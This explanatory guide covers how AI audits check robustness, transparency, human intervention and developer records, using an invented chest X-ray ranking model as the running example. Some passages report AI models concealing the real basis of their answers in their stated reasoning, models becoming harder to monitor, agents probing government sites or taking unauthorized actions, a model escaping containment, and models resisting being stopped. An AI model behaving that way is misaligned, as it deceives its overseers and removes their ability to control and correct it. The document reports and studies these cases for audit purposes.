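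Finally, the auditor checks whether the developer repeated the tests after changing the model, because a newer version may be less robust. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared three of Anthropic's models. On the two types of attack that all three faced, the success rate was 5.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.2% for the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a different AI model to generate the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. Even so, it would have been a mistake to assume that Fable 5.1 was as robust as Fable 5.

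Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reassessing robustness at planned intervals and after important events, such as retraining, a move to a new setting, a failure or the discovery of a new kind of attack. Retesting after every minor change would be wasteful. If the X-ray company changes the color of a button in the queue software, it doesn't need to repeat the noise test, but it should if it changes how the software prepares images for the model. The chest X-ray trial avoids having to decide which model changes call for a retest by locking its models during the trial. All these tests assume that the model behaves the same way in use as it did in testing, which is less certain for advanced language models.

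### A proposed set of requirements

In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published a general list of what robustness audits should cover. They screened 2,890 records from the research literature, kept 74 studies, and derived 43 requirements from them. For example, an audit should define its claim and exclusions, check the quality of the test data, and report how limited access restricts its conclusions.

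They then asked practitioners to rate each requirement. The 128 people whose answers they used gave 5,504 ratings, of which 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree". Two respondents pointed out that the list did not cover components from other companies, so Owotogbe and colleagues added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated. Under this requirement, auditors should identify the outside models, data, software and services that a system depends on, and assess how a failure or change in them could affect the system.

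The high level of agreement is weak evidence that the list is right, because few people would object to a statement such as "check the quality of the data". Only 143 of the 1,720 people invited (8.3%) responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on audits. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year of experience assessing or auditing robustness, and another 41% had one to three years. The literature search was also limited to papers containing words such as "interview" or "survey", so it probably missed many technical studies of robustness.

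The written comments may be more useful than the ratings. Owotogbe and colleagues classified 394 of the 586 comments as refinements, and several respondents wanted lighter requirements for low-risk systems. The list seems like a reasonable reminder of what to check, but nobody has tried it in a real audit. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest having several auditors assess the same system, with and without the requirements, and comparing which tests they choose and what they conclude.

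## How is transparency audited?

A transparency auditor asks whether the required information about a model is there, whether it is true, and whether its readers can use it. A document can pass one of these tests and fail another. The X-ray company could write a clear one-page guide that is wrong. It could also publish a complete and accurate 300-page description of its model, and a radiologist on the night shift still wouldn't know what to do with a scan from an unlisted machine.

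### Readers and their documents

The auditor starts by listing who needs information and what they have to decide. As Allison-Hope and Wallace point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026), a benchmark score may help a customer but is unlikely to mean much to an investor or a policymaker. For the X-ray model, the list might look like this:

| Reader | Decision | Document |
|---|---|---|
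| Radiology department (the operator) | When to rely on the ranking and when to turn it off | Instructions for use |
| Hospital management (the business customer) | Whether the model suits the hospital's patients and machines | Model card or system card |
| Patients (the affected people) | Whether to ask about a delay or complain | Short notice in plain language |
| Regulators | Whether the company may sell the model | Technical documentation, with datasheets |
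| The public | Whether to accept this use of AI | Published model card or summary |

A datasheet describes a dataset, including who collected it, how they labeled and filtered it, and what it is unsuitable for. A model card is a short description of a model, usually with its intended use, test results and known limitations. Technical documentation, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, is a much longer file on the design, data, tests and risks.

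A system card covers a model together with its safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model, but Fable has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A customer who read only about the model would not know which of these tasks each product will refuse.

### Missing information

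The auditor goes through the criteria and checks whether each required item is there. Searching by heading doesn't work well. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) counted 947 different section names in the cards it analyzed, and information about usage alone appeared under 97 of them.

The missing item may also be in another document that the card links to. *ES-Trace* (2026), a study of what developers of code-writing models disclose about matters such as labor practices and environmental impact, recommends following these links and reporting how far the search went. An auditor who reads only the card might wrongly conclude that the company disclosed nothing about the people who labeled its data. But instructions that take three links to reach are of little use to a radiologist in a busy department.

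Cards tend to be weakest on what a customer most needs to know. According to *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), they consistently describe the quality of the data, the process and the results, but rarely explain which factors affect accuracy. For the X-ray model, one such factor is the type of machine. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that similarly found notable gaps on limitations and evaluation procedures.

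Some disclosed information doesn't help anyone. California and the EU require certain developers to provide summaries of their training data. Orr (2026) objects in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the practices, standards and reasoning behind the data stay hidden. For example, if the X-ray company listed the hospitals that supplied its scans, readers still wouldn't learn that a filter had removed 30% (an invented number) of the scans taken on portable machines.

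### Checking the X-ray model's card

In this invented example, the X-ray company's model card contains 40 factual statements. The auditor separates the statements, since one sentence can contain several, and looks for a record that supports each one. The company's records match 34, contradict two and contain nothing about the other four. A statement with no record may still be true, because the company may have lost the record or never made one.

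The 85% match rate is not very informative because some statements matter far more than others. Allison-Hope and Wallace explain that in formal company reporting, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably influence the main readers' decisions. The auditor can grade each of the six problems by asking whether knowing about it would have changed a hospital's decision to buy the model or how the hospital used it.

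| Statement on the card | What the auditor found | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| On each of the four listed portable machines, the model places at least 90% of urgent scans in the top tenth of the queue. | The test result for the fourth machine is 86%. | Serious |
| The company trained the model on 212,000 scans. | The dataset contains 211,400. | Minor |
| The model works equally well for women and men. | Nobody calculated separate results. | Serious |
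| Two radiologists marked every training scan. | The labels do not identify who made them. | Moderate |
| Training took nine days. | The company deleted the log. | Minor |
| The first hospital began using the model in March. | The company has no dated record of this. | Minor |

The auditor can conclude from the statement about the portable machines alone that the card is materially wrong. A hospital with the fourth machine would leave the ranking on, and some patients too ill to move would wait longer. If the card had only the three minor errors, the auditor could ask for corrections and still accept it. A card with 39 correct statements and one serious error can therefore be worse than a card with several trivial errors.

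If the company recorded each patient's sex, it can easily check the claim about women and men by calculating the result for each sex from the existing test. Otherwise it should remove the claim. The auditor should also check whether the errors make the model look better or worse than it is. Careless mistakes would sometimes make it look worse, so if every serious error makes it look better, the auditor has reason to check the rest of the card more closely.

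The auditor also looks for omissions by starting from the test results, exceptions and incident reports and checking whether the card covers them. If the company knew that the model misses small collapsed lungs but left this out, the card would mislead hospitals even if all 40 statements in it were true.

The auditor should open the cited records, because a citation alone is weak evidence. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) evaluated a tool that writes model cards with a language model. About 54% of the cards were entirely correct, and the others typically had one faulty section. About 60% of the errors misreported the cited source, 23% went beyond what it supported, and 17% referred to files that did not exist or that the reviewers could not verify. People who write cards by hand can make the same mistakes.

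### Testing documents on their readers

An auditor can test whether readers can use a document by giving it to some of them with a task to complete. For example, the auditor could give the X-ray model's instructions to ten radiologists who had no part in writing them, and ask what to do with a scan from a portable machine that is not on the list. If only four find the right answer within two minutes (invented numbers), the instructions fail the test, even if the answer is on page 31. Asking the radiologists whether the instructions seem clear is a weaker test, because people often think they have understood something when they haven't.

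The auditor should also check when and where readers get the document. A hospital, for example, needs the model card before it signs the contract. To check whether staff can find the instructions while they are working, the auditor can ask someone on the night shift to find them.

### Explanations of single outputs

All these documents describe the model as a whole, whereas an explanation covers a single output, such as why the model gave one scan a low score. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) combines transparency and explainability into one requirement, while Verma and colleagues treat them as distinct. The distinction is useful for an auditor because checking an explanation requires testing the model as well as reading the company's records.

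Software for medical images often explains a score with a heat map, which colors the areas that supposedly influenced the model most. The explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed. A radiologist can't judge faithfulness by looking at the map, because a heat map centered on the lung will seem sensible whether or not the model used the lung.

To test the heat map, the auditor covers the colored area with gray, runs the model again and compares the scores. The auditor then does the same with other areas of equal size. In an example with invented numbers, the model gives a scan an urgency score of 0.91. Covering the colored part of the lung lowers the score only to 0.88, but covering a corner of the image lowers it to 0.35. The corner contains a letter that one hospital prints on scans from its emergency room. The model has apparently learned to use the letter, and the heat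 map did not show this.

One such result isn't conclusive, because the model never saw gray patches in training and the patch itself may change the score. The auditor should repeat the test on many scans and fill the covered area in different ways.

### Language models' stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning may not show how the model actually reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the reasoning as faithful if the information in the question reaches the answer through it and the model cannot bypass it.

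Researchers have tested for shortcuts by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes, then letting the model finish. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the part they changed. An auditor can't tell which steps matter just by reading them, so *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important steps seem with how important they are.

Another method is to plant a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint toward a randomly chosen wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored it. If a model switched to that answer, he counted it as influenced and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

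Young tested 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 498 questions. When a hint influenced a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

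These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young's main judge, a Claude model, found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of all influenced cases, while a combination of keyword search and three other AI judges found one in 82.6%. For the model Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of Young's hints but 39% of the less explicit hints in an earlier Anthropic study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). An auditor who reports such a percentage therefore also needs to report the hints and the judging method.

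Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

AI agents also get information from emails, files and other tools, and their stated reasoning seems to be less reliable when they use it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions that came with signs of the user's preferences, such as their political views. These signs came from either the user's message or a tool, and either stated the preference directly or left the model to infer it, for instance from the user's browsing history. Every model was more likely to say it had tailored its answer when the preference was stated directly, and also when it came from the user's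 message rather than a tool.

Gema and colleagues calculate how often a model tailors its answer without admitting it as

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR).

CFR is the share of answers that follow the preference, and VCR is the share of those answers where the decision to tailor them appears in the reasoning. If half of the answers follow the preference and the decision appears in the reasoning for 40% of those (invented numbers), the model tailors 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all its answers without the decision appearing in its reasoning. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tools and user messages. An auditor of an agent should therefore plant hints in the tools the agent will use, since testing with user messages alone may give too favorable a result.

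Incomplete reasoning can still be useful evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", and that reading their reasoning worked far better than watching only their actions and answers. But that study included models as old as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer evidence is less encouraging. In September 2026, Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* reported that safety researchers think OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. It based this on two indirect measures: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how far it can control what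 it writes. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

OpenAI has promised to include monitorability results in the system cards of its future frontier reasoning models for as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. An auditor can check each new card for these results and compare them with those for earlier models.

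### How much developers disclose

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers companies that build large general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

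The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Scores were particularly low for transparency about how companies developed their models.

| Topic | Average score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Eight companies met none of the five indicators. |
| Computing power for training | 26% | Only IBM and Writer disclosed the amount for the final training run. |
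| Acquiring data | 31% | Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. |
| Risks | 32% | Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release. |
| Capabilities | 40% | Twelve companies published test results, but none disclosed how far the test data overlapped with the training data. |

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Its latest fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. Some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies also cooperated less often. Of those the researchers contacted, 14 of 19 submitted reports in 2024, but only seven of 23 did in 2025.

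The scores also describe models that are now old, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. The index mainly measures whether companies disclose information, so a company can earn a point for a statement that an auditor with access to its records would find wrong. It can also earn a point by admitting that it lacks the information and naming the company that has it.

### Trade secrets and misuse

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. A competitor could copy an unusual training method, and an attacker could use a detailed account of how a safeguard fails. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from discussing their training data, but the public has little reason to accept secrecy on those grounds.

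The usual reply is that a developer can disclose different amounts to different readers. The X-ray company could publish a summary, give hospitals the results for each type of machine, and show its training code only to regulators and auditors who have agreed to keep it confidential. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) similarly proposes that a developer testing for fairness can keep its data closed if it documents the test procedure and the limits on access in enough detail for readers to judge how much confidence the results deserve.

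The index partly supports this reply. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues believe disclosing this level of detail does little or no harm to security. IBM met all 34 indicators on the resources behind its model, so a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM put the total cost of its model at only about $10 million, and a frontier developer probably has more to lose from disclosing as much.

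Separate versions work well for hospitals and regulators, who can get what they need under a contract or by law. They do less for patients and the public, who have to trust that someone else has read the full version properly. The auditor can help by comparing the versions. The public version should indicate what the company left out, and nothing in the full version should contradict it. If the company reports 86% for the fourth portable machine in its confidential file but "at least 90% on all listed machines" in its public summary, it can't defend the difference as a trade secret.

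## How is intervenability audited?

An intervenability auditor checks whether people can step in soon enough to prevent harm. Under ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), this requires the system to show its state to whoever controls it, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. ISO/IEC counts every uncertain state as unsafe, so if the radiology manager can't tell whether the X-ray ranking is working, the auditor should report a problem even if the ranking turns out to be fine.

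The specification covers what the system must be able to do, but deliberately leaves open who controls it. The auditor therefore has to ask who has the authority to step in, whether they would notice the problem, whether the mechanism works, and whether anyone has tried it.

### Where people may need to step in

| Intervention | Authority | Seeing the problem | Mechanism | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
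| Halting a training run | May the engineer on call stop it without asking a manager? | Do alerts reach someone at night? | Does the stop reach every computer in the run? | Stop a small practice run |
| Withdrawing a release | Who can overrule the sales department? | Do complaints from different hospitals reach the same person? | Does the company know which hospital uses which version? | Send a test notice that every hospital must confirm |
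| Returning to an earlier checkpoint | Who approves the older model? | Does monitoring compare the new version with the old one? | Does the old checkpoint run on the current software? | Restore it on a test computer |
| Pausing the live system | May the night shift do it? | Does the screen show when the ranking fails? | Does the queue return to order of arrival or go blank? | Hold an unannounced drill |
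| Overriding one decision | May every radiologist move a scan? | Does anyone look at low-ranked scans before their turn? | Does the scan stay in place when the queue updates? | Plant wrong rankings in a test queue |

The authority to halt training matters most when halting is expensive. An engineer who needs a director's permission to halt a costly training run at 3 a.m. may well wait until morning. Frontier developers do halt training. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so in September 2026 for the second time in three months. Anthropic had earlier said that it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed, but it too paused some training, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). A company should therefore prepare for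 a halt even if it doesn't expect one.

The auditor should also ask who may restart the system and on what grounds. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The auditor would want to know which safeguards, what test would show that they work, and who would approve the result.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the X-ray company goes back from checkpoint 12 to checkpoint 8, but has changed how its software prepares the images since checkpoint 8 was saved. Checkpoint 8 may then run without an error message but give wrong scores. To check, the auditor can run, say, 200 stored scans through the restored model and compare the scores with those the company recorded for the same scans when checkpoint 8 was new.

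Researchers have reported that some AI models resisted being stopped in tests, so a stop mechanism should not depend on the model's cooperation.

### Herrmann's six levels

Operators often need to intervene in a system without shutting it down. Herrmann sorts these interventions into six levels by how much mental effort they take, which depends mainly on how far ahead the operator has to plan. Herrmann's hospital examples are invented.

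| Level | What the person does | Herrmann's example | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the system for a while | Stopping automatic parking until a group of children has passed | Turning the ranking off while an engineer recalibrates a machine |
| 2 | Takes over, or changes one decision | Driving by hand past a construction site | Moving one scan to the top |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the current situation | Reducing a self-driving car's speed through a scenic landscape | Placing all emergency-room scans in the top half of the queue tonight |
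| 4 | Makes a change to find out what happens | Having a route planner avoid a road to see if the trip gets faster | Trying a lower threshold for "urgent" on a copy of the queue |
| 5 | Makes a change for a future period | Reducing garden watering for several days | Turning the ranking off next week for a machine that is due for repair |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes | Delaying several appliances until the sun is back on the solar panels | Pausing the ranking at two hospitals that share radiologists |

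Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and has not tested them in experiments. He acknowledges that nobody has built a complete interface of this kind, and that laboratory studies are difficult because the problems are rare and hard to reproduce. An auditor can still use the levels to find missing options. The hospital probably doesn't need all six, but if its software offers only level 1, a department that distrusts the scores from one portable machine has to turn off the ranking for every patient.

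An emergency stop has the same drawback, and restarting after a shutdown may also be slow and awkward. Herrmann points out that people therefore avoid using it and either let the faulty process continue or find a workaround. For example, radiologists who have lost confidence in the ranking might keep a handwritten list of urgent patients, which the next shift may never see. The auditor should ask about such lists, because they suggest that the official ways of stepping in are too crude or too slow.

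The hospital still needs an emergency stop for times when the model itself is faulty.

### A time budget for the X-ray model

Suppose the hospital wants a radiologist to have looked at every waiting scan within 60 minutes of a ranking failure (all numbers in this example are invented). Once the ranking is switched off, a quick look through the queue takes 15 minutes, which leaves 45 minutes for the intervention.

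The monitoring software checks the rankings every 30 minutes, so it can take 30 minutes to detect a failure. The night shift then needs 20 minutes to reach the manager and decide what to do. Switching back to order of arrival takes another 10, including finding the login and checking that every screen has updated. The total is

30 + 20 + 10 = 60 minutes,

which is 15 minutes over the limit.

A better off switch cannot solve this problem. Even if switching took no time at all, the intervention would take 50 minutes. The hospital could let the night shift decide without the manager, but the decision would then have to take no more than five minutes. If the software instead checks the rankings every 10 minutes, the total is

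10 + 20 + 10 = 40 minutes,

which meets the limit with five minutes to spare.

More frequent checks have less data to work with. If 30 scans arrive in half an hour, a 10-minute check has only about ten new scans, so it will raise more false alarms or miss smaller problems. Checking every 10 minutes therefore doesn't guarantee that a fault will be detected within 10 minutes. The auditor should introduce a known fault into a test copy and measure how long the software takes to detect it.

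The auditor also has to establish when the company starts timing the procedure. Timing should start when the ranking fails, but the alarm time is the easiest to find in the logs. Measured from the alarm, the original procedure takes only 30 minutes and appears to pass.

The delay can also come after staff have acknowledged an alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a September 2026 incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A company that measured only how fast its staff acknowledge alerts would have rated this response as excellent despite the failed shutdown.

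### Drills, logs and the night shift

A drill tests all the steps together. To avoid delaying real patients, the auditor and a senior radiologist could set up a copy of the queue with old scans. They could then introduce a fault during a night shift without telling the staff when, and the auditor would time detection, decision and switching separately. Because a copy may behave differently from the real system, the hospital should also turn off the live ranking once, at a quiet time and with an extra radiologist on duty.

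Suppose five drills take 36, 38, 39, 41 and 58 minutes. The average is 42.4 minutes, which is under the 45-minute limit, but the hospital failed one drill in five. The auditor should report the slowest drill and find out what delayed it, such as the manager's phone being off.

Even five successes would not show that the procedure is reliable. If it failed 45% of the time, and the drills were independent, the chance of five successes in a row would still be

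0.55^5 ≈ 0.05.

Drills are better at uncovering specific faults, such as an expired password, than at measuring how often an intervention will fail.

To test whether a training run can be stopped, the company can start a small run on the same kind of computers, trigger an alert and check that everything stops. It should then wait to see whether the run restarts, because software that manages long runs often restarts them automatically after a crash and may treat a deliberate stop as a crash.

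Logs of past interventions show how people acted in real situations. For each intervention, the auditor checks how long it took and what reason the person gave. Herrmann recommends recording reasons because frequent, similar interventions suggest that the system needs changing. Suppose radiologists moved scans from the same portable machine up the queue 60 times in a month. The company should then fix the model instead of relying on the radiologists to keep correcting it. If the hospital's incident reports describe three bad nights but the log contains no interventions, people either could not step in or did not try.

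The auditor should also check when each intervention ended. Herrmann points out that everyone affected needs to know whether an intervention is still active. If the night shift turns off the ranking without telling anyone, the day shift may assume the scan at the top is the most urgent.

Night-shift staff are worth interviewing because they have fewer colleagues to ask and may not be able to reach the company's support line. The auditor can ask each person separately what they would do if the ranking failed now, and have them show where they would click. If three people name three different managers to call, staff aren't following the written procedure.

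The auditor should also ask what happened to the last person who turned the ranking off. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a chapter of a course on data protection, warns that people may be afraid to override a system if doing so puts them behind with their work or risks reprisals from their bosses. Herrmann expects many employees to reject an AI system's output only if their organization backs them. Interviews may be the best evidence of whether people dare to use an off switch, although they are poor evidence that it works.

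### Do human overseers catch errors?

Companies often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in when needed, and one "over the loop", who sets goals and reviews overall results. At the hospital, the manager is on the loop. Nobody approves each ranking, and the radiologist may not open a low-ranked scan for hours.

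Even people who see the case may miss the error because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the X-ray example. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. They had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that supposedly came from an AI program, but the researchers had chosen them and made 12 of them wrong. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story.

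The table shows how often the other five made the wrong decision about a follow-up scan in those 12 cases. The false result was "normal" in four cases and "abnormal" in eight.

| Session | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

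The increase in missed cancers is large but quite uncertain, because it comes from only four X-rays and five radiologists. The 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% figure runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers. When the AI result was right, they did better than without it, so the experiment doesn't show that hospitals should avoid AI.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,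 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Training doctors about AI did not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was a 2025 randomized trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while the group given advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Because no group worked without AI, some of this gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice.

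The effort needed to correct an error matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favorable attitude toward AI. If moving a scan takes six clicks and a written explanation, radiologists will probably move fewer.

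*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more encouraging results. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented information) in 6.5% of the answers from the model AMIE. When cardiologists oversaw the model, they usually identified the hallucinations, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. The test is more realistic than one with planted errors because the model made these mistakes itself. But the 6.5% includes only hallucinations the cardiologists noticed, so the true rate could be higher.

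A better display may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's advice either alone or with two cues: the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. Half of the advice contained deliberate errors. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light can help only when the other models detect the error, so the auditor should also test errors that all three models miss.

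### Oversight that exists only on paper

These experiments suggest that "a radiologist reviews the result" describes a control without showing that it works. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, accordingly treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need to be evaluated directly.

The auditor can measure the review by planting errors. Suppose the X-ray company's risk assessment assumes that radiologists catch 95% of wrongly ranked urgent scans. The auditor puts 20 such scans into a test queue, and the radiologists catch nine, or 45% (all numbers in this example are invented). If the model ranks 4% of urgent scans too low, the company expects

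4% × 0.05 = 0.2%

of urgent scans to stay there. At the measured rate, the result is

4% × 0.55 = 2.2%,

or 11 times as many. With only 20 planted scans, the 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate runs from about 26% to 66%, but even the top of that range is far below 95%.

The test shouldn't contain too many planted errors, because radiologists who find one on every screen will become more careful than usual. The auditor also has to distinguish automation bias from ordinary mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a method that counts how often people who were right at first change their answer after seeing a wrong result from the system. In the hospital's test, each radiologist would judge a scan without its ranking, then judge the scan again after seeing the ranking.

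If the review performs badly, the hospital can make it easier to move a scan, or have someone check a random sample of low-ranked scans early. Herrmann also mentions having employees consider what they would decide before they look at the AI system's proposal. This takes more time, so it may not be practical for every scan.

An audit can itself affect how people behave. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists raised more false alarms when they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file than when they believed it would be deleted. The researchers suggest that people are less willing to disagree with an AI system if the disagreement is recorded. Auditors need such records, so hospitals should make clear that they will not treat a disagreement as a mistake.

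### Correcting or erasing a person's data

In the data protection sense of intervenability, the person seeking a change may be the patient. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* explains that EU law requires safeguards for decisions based solely on automated processing, including the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision. An auditor can submit a test request and check whether the person who answers it has the power to change the result.

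Erasing data from a trained model is harder. The X-ray company can delete a scan from its dataset if it can find it, but this does not change the model. During training, each scan slightly adjusted many parameters that other scans also adjusted, so no particular parameter contains any one patient's data. Likewise, if a radiologist wrongly marked a scan as "not urgent", correcting the label does not change the model until the company trains it again.

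The most reliable solution is to retrain the model without the scan. If the scan was used only in post-training, the company can start from the checkpoint it saved just before. It can also prepare for such requests by dividing the scans into, say, ten groups, training a separate model on each and averaging their scores. A request to erase one scan then affects only one of the ten models. If five requests arrive at once and the scans are in random groups, the company has to retrain on average

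10 × (1 − 0.9^5) ≈ 4.1

models. The drawback is that each model learns from only a tenth of the scans, so the ranking may be less accurate.

Faster methods, often called approximate unlearning, adjust the existing parameters to reduce the influence of certain examples. They need less computation than retraining but are harder to audit, because the influence may only be hidden. A filter that stops a language model from mentioning someone's name can also hide information without removing it. The auditor can test for this by asking about the person without using the name. If the model still gives their details, the company has not erased them.

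To check that a model was retrained without erased data, the auditor can trace some past erasure requests through the records. The records should show that the scan and any duplicates are missing from the new dataset, that the new training run used that dataset, and that hospitals are using the resulting model. The auditor can then test the model. Models often do slightly better on examples they were trained on, so if this one does better on several hundred erased scans than on similar scans it never saw, the erasure probably failed. The difference is usually too small to detect for a single scan, and finding no difference doesn't prove that the data is gone.

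Planted examples give a clearer result. The company could train a test model on data that includes 100 artificial scans with an unusual mark and deliberately wrong labels, confirm that the model has learned the wrong answers, and then erase the scans using its normal procedure. If the model still gives the wrong answers for scans with that mark, the procedure does not work.

Finally, the auditor should check the old checkpoints. The X-ray company keeps checkpoint 8 in case checkpoint 12 fails, but checkpoint 8 may have been trained on scans that patients have since asked the company to erase. Restoring it would use their data again. The company needs to record which erasure requests each checkpoint predates and keep at least one earlier version that it can still use.

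## How are the developer's records verified?

An auditor checks that every requirement has a test and a result, and that the developer's records are true and describe the model customers use. Matching requirements with results is fairly easy, but establishing that the records are true is harder, especially if the developer won't hand over the model.

Suppose the X-ray company has 30 requirements for its model (the numbers are invented). The auditor lists each one next to its test and result. Three requirements have no test. Another three have results only for checkpoint 11, because the company didn't repeat those tests after retraining. The company has therefore verified only 24 of the 30 requirements for checkpoint 12.

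The auditor also has to read the tests, because some may be too weak. For instance, if the requirement is that a manager can turn off the ranking within two minutes, the company may have checked only that the button appears on the screen. The auditor should also look for results without a matching requirement. If the company tested scans of children but has no requirement for them, it may have dropped the requirement after a poor result.

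### Tracing a release backwards

Traceability is the ability to follow a released model back to its tests, training run, code and data. The auditor should start with the model running at a hospital, because the company's archive may contain the right model while the hospital runs a different one. The trace relies on hashes, short fingerprints of files.

| Record | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
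| Deployed model | Copies the model file from a hospital's computer |
| File hash | Calculates the file's hash and looks it up in the company's list of releases |
| Checkpoint | Checks that the company's stored copy of checkpoint 12 has the same hash |
| Training configuration | Finds the run that saved checkpoint 12 and the settings it used |
| Code version | Checks that the approvals for this version are older than the run |
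| Data version | Compares the stored dataset's hash with the one in the run's log |
| Evaluation report | Checks that the report gives the hash of the deployed model |
| Sign-off | Checks that it names the same hash and is later than the report |

A mistake in the evaluation report is easy to miss, because a report on checkpoint 11 looks just like one on checkpoint 12 unless it includes the checkpoint's hash.

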